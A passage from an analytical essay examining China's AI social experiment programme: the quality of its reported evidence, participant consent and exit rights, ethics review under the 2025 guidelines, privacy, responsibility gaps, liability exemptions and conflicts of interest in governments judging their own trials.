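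Outside researchers are more cautious, as the titles of *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* and *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) show. Without human data, nobody can tell a realistic artificial society from a merely plausible one. On current evidence, AgentSociety can supplement fieldwork, for example by helping a team choose which of ten policies to try first.

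### What the bases have reported

Su gave the programme's largest figures in June 2025 at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025), the programme had 92 bases, more than 2,000 application scenarios and about 30,000 participants, or about 15 participants per scenario. Su did not say who counted as a participant. If they were the people under study, a typical scenario could detect only a very large effect on its own. If they were staff and researchers, the figure doesn't measure sample size. Either way, the totals measure the programme's activity, and Su called it an "application program".

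At the same event Su presented a book of ten case studies, written with Zhou Chaonan, the chair of Runze. It came from the team's first study in several Chinese cities, including Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The cases cover fairer access to education in remote mountain areas, workplace safety, productivity, social governance and public health. Su valued them because ordinary people had created them, and said that Springer would publish the book in 2026.

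The Internet Governance Forum's report of the same title (2025) describes the book as a showcase of China's exemplary practices. Such cases may well show what is possible, but they cannot show how often AI fails, or whether the same places would have improved without it. Zhou's company also sells the computing power that AI runs on, so one of the two authors has a commercial interest in AI's spread. The forum's report also mentions a new index for assessing the social effects of generative AI, which could make results from different places easier to compare.

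At the launch, Dou Guimei, who heads Tsinghua University Primary School and co-directs Tsinghua's experimental base, gave a detailed example of deployment. Dou said the school uses AI to plan lessons, has data platforms, solar power and smart sports fields, and has sent a proposal for low-carbon campuses to more than 10,000 pupils around the world. Digital Watch's record of Dou's account includes no figures for energy saved or for anything pupils learned.

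More specific results come from education, the field of 19 of the 82 specialised bases. Tong's three-month test of 100 education apps was not Su's study and was mainly software testing. It found no obvious conflict with sound teaching practice, and many apps could match exercises to a pupil's past mistakes. The testers found no extra charges and fewer advertising links than in the first half of the year, but they also found crashes, bundled plug-ins and companies that handled personal data carelessly.

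Tong's university, Beijing Normal, is one of six institutions that the education ministry chose to run AI experiments in education. Its researchers report in the newsletter that they tested an average of 150 popular education apps a year between 2016 and 2022 and passed the results to government and companies. They credit this feedback with an average fall of more than 30% in advertising links. But in August 2019 eight government departments ordered a clean-up of education apps, with a register of apps due by the end of that year. The researchers had no comparison group of apps that received no feedback, so they cannot separate the effect of their feedback from that of the clean-up.

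The same team made one comparison between groups, sampling 1,800 lessons at ten secondary and ten primary schools from 2019 to 2021. Some teachers had support from a system that monitored the use of education apps and intervened when necessary. The team concluded that these teachers had a better sense of when to use AI tools, and that teachers and parents were careful with children's information. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a description of deployment. However, the team chose the lessons at random but does not say that it assigned teachers to the support at random, so keener teachers may have ended up with it. The team also gives no effect size, so readers cannot tell whether the difference was large or trivial.

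In another project, the team trained 5,039 head teachers from 4,517 schools across seven provinces between 2018 and 2022. In follow-up interviews, 81% said they knew the specific steps for making their campus digital. The team does not report how many knew them before the training, or give a comparison with untrained heads. Self-reports like these can also be wrong, as when Becker's programmers misjudged whether AI had saved them time.

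At East China Normal University, another of the bases, a network of researchers and schools collects trials by individual teachers. Li Mengfei, who teaches at Yan'an High School in Shanghai, asked pupils to read classical Chinese aloud to software that recognised their speech and scored it. Li reported that their reading and knowledge of the language improved, and that shy pupils could complete the task without reciting in front of a teacher. Fieldwork can reveal changes like the one for shy pupils, which a test of the software would miss. The evidence that the software improved pupils' reading and knowledge is weaker, because pupils normally improve over a school term and may also have learned to read in a way that the software scores highly.

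Peking University's base uses a different kind of evidence, teachers' written accounts of their experience with AI in the classroom. In March 2022 it taught more than 200 teachers to write these accounts and received nearly 100 pieces, on subjects such as relations between teachers and pupils and the role of families. Researchers can use such accounts to decide which effects to look for, but not to measure them.

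All these results date from June 2022 or earlier, within nine months of the government naming the bases, so they reflect an early stage of the programme. The newsletter also reviews a South Korean study of "flipped" classrooms, where pupils watch lessons at home and use class time for discussion. The reviewer called the findings doubtful because every pupil had received the new teaching, leaving no control group, and added that a television crew had filmed throughout, which could have produced a Hawthorne effect. The head teachers' survey and the Shanghai reading trial also lacked control groups, which is just as serious a problem for them.

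## How are the people in the experiments protected?

An experiment that looks for AI's harms may expose people to them. To find out whether a diagnostic system makes doctors careless, researchers have to watch doctors use it on patients. Drug trials raise the same problem, but each volunteer decides whether to join. In an AI social experiment, a school or city office usually agrees first, and the pupils or residents find the AI already in place. They can't easily avoid it, because pupils are expected to attend mathematics lessons and residents have to claim benefits from their own city.

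Tong describes a case, unrelated to AI, in which the harm lasted for decades. From the late 1970s Singapore sorted schoolchildren into streams by ability, which Tong counts as a social experiment. Pupils could hardly opt out, since this was the national school system. Fewer of them dropped out, but some in the weaker streams felt inferior and stopped trying, and some in the stronger streams did not want them as friends. In 2019 the education minister announced that streaming would end. Tong's evidence about the children's feelings is thin, because it comes from a widely shared video.

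### What Su and the regulators ask for

In Su and Huang's 2019 article, the main protection is the small scale of each experiment, which protects people outside it but not the participants. Su and Huang also want developers to control ethical problems throughout a technology's life, but they don't mention consent or ethics review for the experiments. In *智能社会研究*, Su and co-authors list privacy and ethics among the effects of AI that researchers should study. Their experimentalist governance makes consent even harder to obtain, because if people everywhere explore the limits of AI by trial and adjustment, they never formally join an experiment and can't leave it.

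The regulators' 2025 guidelines require anyone running an AI social experiment to follow the principles they set out, although the guidelines as a whole are voluntary.

| Safeguard | What the regulators ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A way to detect ethical risks, written into the plan | How much risk should stop the experiment |
| Emergency plans | Plans drawn up in advance | Who can set them in motion |
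| Ethics review | "Necessary" review | Who decides what is necessary, and who reviews |
| Fair sampling | Fair treatment of vulnerable groups | Whether this means including them or sparing them the risk |
| Informed consent | Telling users that a product uses AI, and what it can and can't do | Consent to the research, and people who aren't users |
| Exit | A simple way to stop using a product or service | What happens to data already collected |
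| Traceable responsibility | Defined duties, and accountability for accidents and ethical conflicts | Who compensates an injured participant |

"Necessary" review could mean whatever review the law requires. That would be a fairly strong requirement, because Chinese rules in force since December 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies to review research that tests, surveys or observes people, or uses their personal data. Almost every AI social experiment does at least one of these. But it could also mean review when the partners see a need for it, which would leave the decision to the three organisations that want the experiment to go ahead.

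The regulators plan a separate standard on the procedure, content and categories of ethics review, which may settle the matter. According to the newsletter's summary, the government's 2021 call for experimental bases required applicants to have suitable technology, a typical setting, money, a leadership structure and a workable plan, but not an ethics committee.

### Consent to a product or to an experiment

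Under the guidelines' consent clause, a pupil with an AI tutor should be told that the tutor is AI and sometimes gets sums wrong. The clause doesn't require anyone to tell the pupil that researchers are comparing schools, which records they will keep, or for how long. A pupil could therefore agree to use the tutor without agreeing to take part in a study of it.

Pupils in the control group don't use the tutor, so the clause doesn't cover them, even though they take the same tests and fill in the same questionnaires. They may also miss out on something useful, which is defensible while nobody knows whether the tutor works, but less so once early results show that it does. Giving the control schools the tutor later, as in the lottery design described earlier, reduces the unfairness but doesn't replace consent.

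The clause doesn't cover bystanders either. Xu reports that China has opened more than 35,000 km of road to trials of self-driving cars and issued more than 10,000 test licences. A pedestrian crossing in front of one of these cars is not a user, unlike its passengers. *基于技术社会实验的自动驾驶伦理风险生成与治理* (2026), a paper on the ethical risks of self-driving cars, argues in its abstract that their rollout has forced society to serve as a testing laboratory. It attributes this to slow regulation, misleading marketing and conflicts over permission to use the roads. It proposes judging the cars in real traffic, by public acceptance as well as technical performance, and involving affected groups in the process.

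Some collective arrangement like this is unavoidable, because researchers cannot ask every pedestrian for consent. In 2016 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed that a democratically legitimate body should approve experiments with new technology, and that the people affected should be able to influence how the experiments are run. He later co-wrote a paper on trials in schools, *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025).

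In other cases, asking for consent would defeat the purpose. One of Xu's examples of experimentalist governance is a platform in Luqiao, a district of the city of Taizhou, that combines bank, court and police records to score the risk of illegal fundraising. The people it scores don't use it and may never hear of it, and telling them would warn any fraudsters among them. People scored this way need a legal limit on which records officials can combine, and a way to challenge a wrong score.

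People who depend on a public service are in the weakest position. China's personal information law lets public bodies process personal data without consent where their legal duties require it, so an office that tests AI on benefit claims may not need the claimants' consent. The regulators want an alternative for people who can't get the technology or struggle to use it. They also ask for respect for people's differing willingness to use it, but they don't promise an alternative for those who could use it and would rather not.

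Other Chinese rules are clearer. The national AI ethics norms of 2021, reprinted in the newsletter, give people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, to stop using it at any time and to halt the system. Since June 2025, organisations that verify identity by face recognition have had to offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. A resident who doesn't want to be scanned at the housing estate's gate can therefore ask for another way in. A similar rule in the guidelines would protect a patient at the only clinic in town.

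### Privacy, deception and dirty hands

Yu Xue and Li Lun see social experiments as a useful way to control AI's risks. Yu defended them again in *人工智能伦理治理的实验方法论探究* (2024), a paper on experimental methods in AI ethics. But in their 2023 paper, the two argue that the experiments have a "second-order" ethical problem. Researchers run them partly to settle ethical questions about AI, and raise new ones by doing so. Both the dangers and the remedies are hard to judge beforehand.

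Researchers can't warn participants about a risk that the experiment is meant to discover, which weakens informed consent. They can only tell participants that some risks are unknown, and ask for consent again when they learn more. The guidelines provide for early warnings but don't require the partners to pass them on to participants.

Yu Xue and Li Lun name privacy as one of the specific problems, and the long observation Su calls for makes it worse. A project led by Tong traced ten years in the lives of several hundred children known for their devotion to their parents. It also aimed to test whether sensors and AI analysis could reliably assess pupils' abilities, knowledge and emotions. The newsletter does not mention how the children or their parents agreed to this. A child whose parents consent when the child is eight may wish at eighteen that they had refused. The regulators list life,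 health, liberty and property among people's basic rights, but mention privacy by name only as a subject for future standards.

Researchers running field experiments may be tempted to deceive participants, since people who don't know they are being studied can't change their behaviour in response (the Hawthorne effect). In *生成式人工智能社会实验的伦理问题及治理*, Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024) warn of another kind of deception that comes with generative AI, "dishonest anthropomorphism". Systems trained on human conversation seem to have human-like minds, which can exploit people's readiness to treat them as human and dull their judgement. A participant who learned on the first day that a companion was a program may feel otherwise six months later, so one notice at the start isn't enough. The guidelines require disclosure of what a product can do but have no rule on when researchers may conceal a study's purpose.

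"Dirty hands" is a term from political philosophy for doing wrong to achieve a good end. In an AI experiment, this would most likely mean letting some people come to harm so that later policy can protect many more. Suppose that, halfway through a trial, doctors with a diagnostic tool seem to be missing more tumours than doctors without it, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Stopping the trial would protect the current patients, but continuing could produce evidence strong enough to keep the tool out of every other hospital.

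Yu Xue and Li Lun adopt four principles from the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for people's own choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They also want comprehensive ethics review to minimize risk and ensure that researchers use the best method. The guidelines partly reflect all four principles, so on paper they answer much of the criticism. But they don't resolve the conflict in the hospital case between avoiding harm now and doing good later, and the four principles have no fixed ranking, so someone has to decide case by case. That makes the vague wording on ethics review the most serious weakness in the guidelines. An independent committee could at least set a stopping point before the trial began.

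### Who answers for harm?

Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng distinguish four types of responsibility gap that can arise when AI contributes to a harm. The types match those the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci defined in 2021. Suppose a city office is testing an AI system that wrongly rejects a disabled resident's claim for benefits.

- **Culpability:** nobody clearly deserves blame. The clerk reasonably trusted the system, its developers could not have foreseen the error, and the researchers were only observing.
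- **Moral accountability:** the people involved can't explain their own conduct. The clerk who approved the rejection can't tell the resident why.
- **Public accountability:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. The office can't say how it reaches decisions, because the company keeps the model secret or nobody understands it.
- **Active responsibility:** people fail to recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm. Each partner assumes that another has checked how the system treats disabled applicants.

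Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which they hope will reconnect people's control over a system with their responsibility for it. In the version Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. At least one person involved in its design or use must also understand it and recognise their own moral responsibility for what it does. At the city office, a named official who knows the system's weaknesses, reads the file and can overturn the decision could provide this control, but not if they had to approve 300 files a day.

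The regulators require defined duties, and systems that others can audit, supervise and trace. This should help the office explain its decisions and help investigators find where an error arose, but it does less for the other gaps. A log can record that the clerk clicked "approve" at 10:42, but not whether the clerk understood the case. Dividing the work among three organisations may even widen the gap in active responsibility, unless the plan names one person who must look for each risk and can stop the trial.

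### Stronger rights, limited liability

Xu proposes the most detailed protections, partly because Xu describes frankly how experiments go wrong. According to Xu, organisers often simplify the risk warnings and cut the time for consent. Companies may hide risks to release a product sooner, or cite trade secrecy when the public asks questions. Harm from a biased algorithm may appear late, and the person harmed may be unable to prove it.

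Under Xu's proposals, organisers would rule out some experiments, grade the risks of the rest and prepare a response for each grade. They would register and publish the plan before starting, and test high-risk applications on a small scale first. Participants would give explicit consent after a plain explanation, and high-risk experiments would require separate or written consent. Participants could leave at any stage without giving a reason, and check whether the organisers were keeping to the plan. These terms are much closer to research consent than the clause in the guidelines is. Xu also wants hearings before an experiment, a channel for objections during it, and clear rules on who has to prove what in court.

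In return, companies would get some exemption from liability. To qualify, they would have to register the risks in advance, carry out the agreed precautions, and report data regularly under third-party supervision. In a trial that tests whether a technology works, they would not be liable for unexpected technical faults if they had followed the plan and stayed within the risk limits. In a wider rollout, the exemption would cover only minor damage caused by the technology's inherent limits. Companies that caused serious harm deliberately or through gross negligence would remain liable.

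There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that fears a lawsuit over every fault will avoid experiments or conceal the results. But Xu does not say who would compensate the participant, or set an explicit limit on the harm that an "unexpected" fault in a technical trial could cause. Harm that looks minor for one person, such as a slightly unfair score, can be large across a city. The EU's AI Act handles this better. Companies that follow the agreed plan for a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test of a new system) and act on the regulator's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines, but they remain liable for damage to third parties.

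### Can a government judge its own experiment?

Tong argues for independent organisers and informed participants less to protect people's rights than to get better evidence, because both help researchers establish objectively how AI changes teaching and what ethical risks it brings. That argument may persuade officials who care more about results than consent. But Tong also wants education authorities to guide the experiments, from their goals and staffing to the use of the data. Tong's own project received money from a joint fund of the education ministry and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. In the team's work on rural schools, provincial education departments both made the policy and applied the technology, and the technical partner was Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras. An organiser with these ties is not independent in the ordinary sense, though the ties do not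 prove bias.

Xu wants research institutes to independently assess both company experiments and government regulation. Xu also wants the government to encourage the institutes' researchers to take part in company experiments and turn the results into products. An institute should not assess an experiment that its own researchers take part in.

Governments can judge some AI applications fairly, but they find it harder to judge their own than other people's. Chinese officials were willing to order a clean-up of commercial education apps, for example. Xu cites a government AI system in Hangzhou's Yuhang district that has processed more than 370,000 incidents since 2024, cut average handling time by over 30% and closed 98.7% of cases. These figures come from a department of the district's Communist Party committee. They may be accurate, but the committee has little incentive to look for residents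 whose cases the system closed without solving the problem.

The programme's design adds to the pressure to report success. According to the newsletter, the 2021 call for bases asked them to produce "demonstrations and models", and a base that reported a failure would not look like a model. Su, the programme's leading advocate, also headed the Cyberspace Administration's national expert group on social experiments in 2021. It would help to publish the measures of success in advance and to let a body with no stake in the project choose the evaluators.

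The newsletter reports on an April 2022 meeting where seven education bases described their work. It mentions no completed ethics review and no complaint from a participant, though reviews may have taken place without being published. Peking University's base came closest to a review, with plans to study early warnings of unfairness and to draft rules on which AI products schools may admit. The absence of complaints would be reassuring only if participants knew they were in an experiment and had somewhere to complain. Under Tong's arrangement, a parent who objected to an experiment might have to complain to the education authority guiding it.
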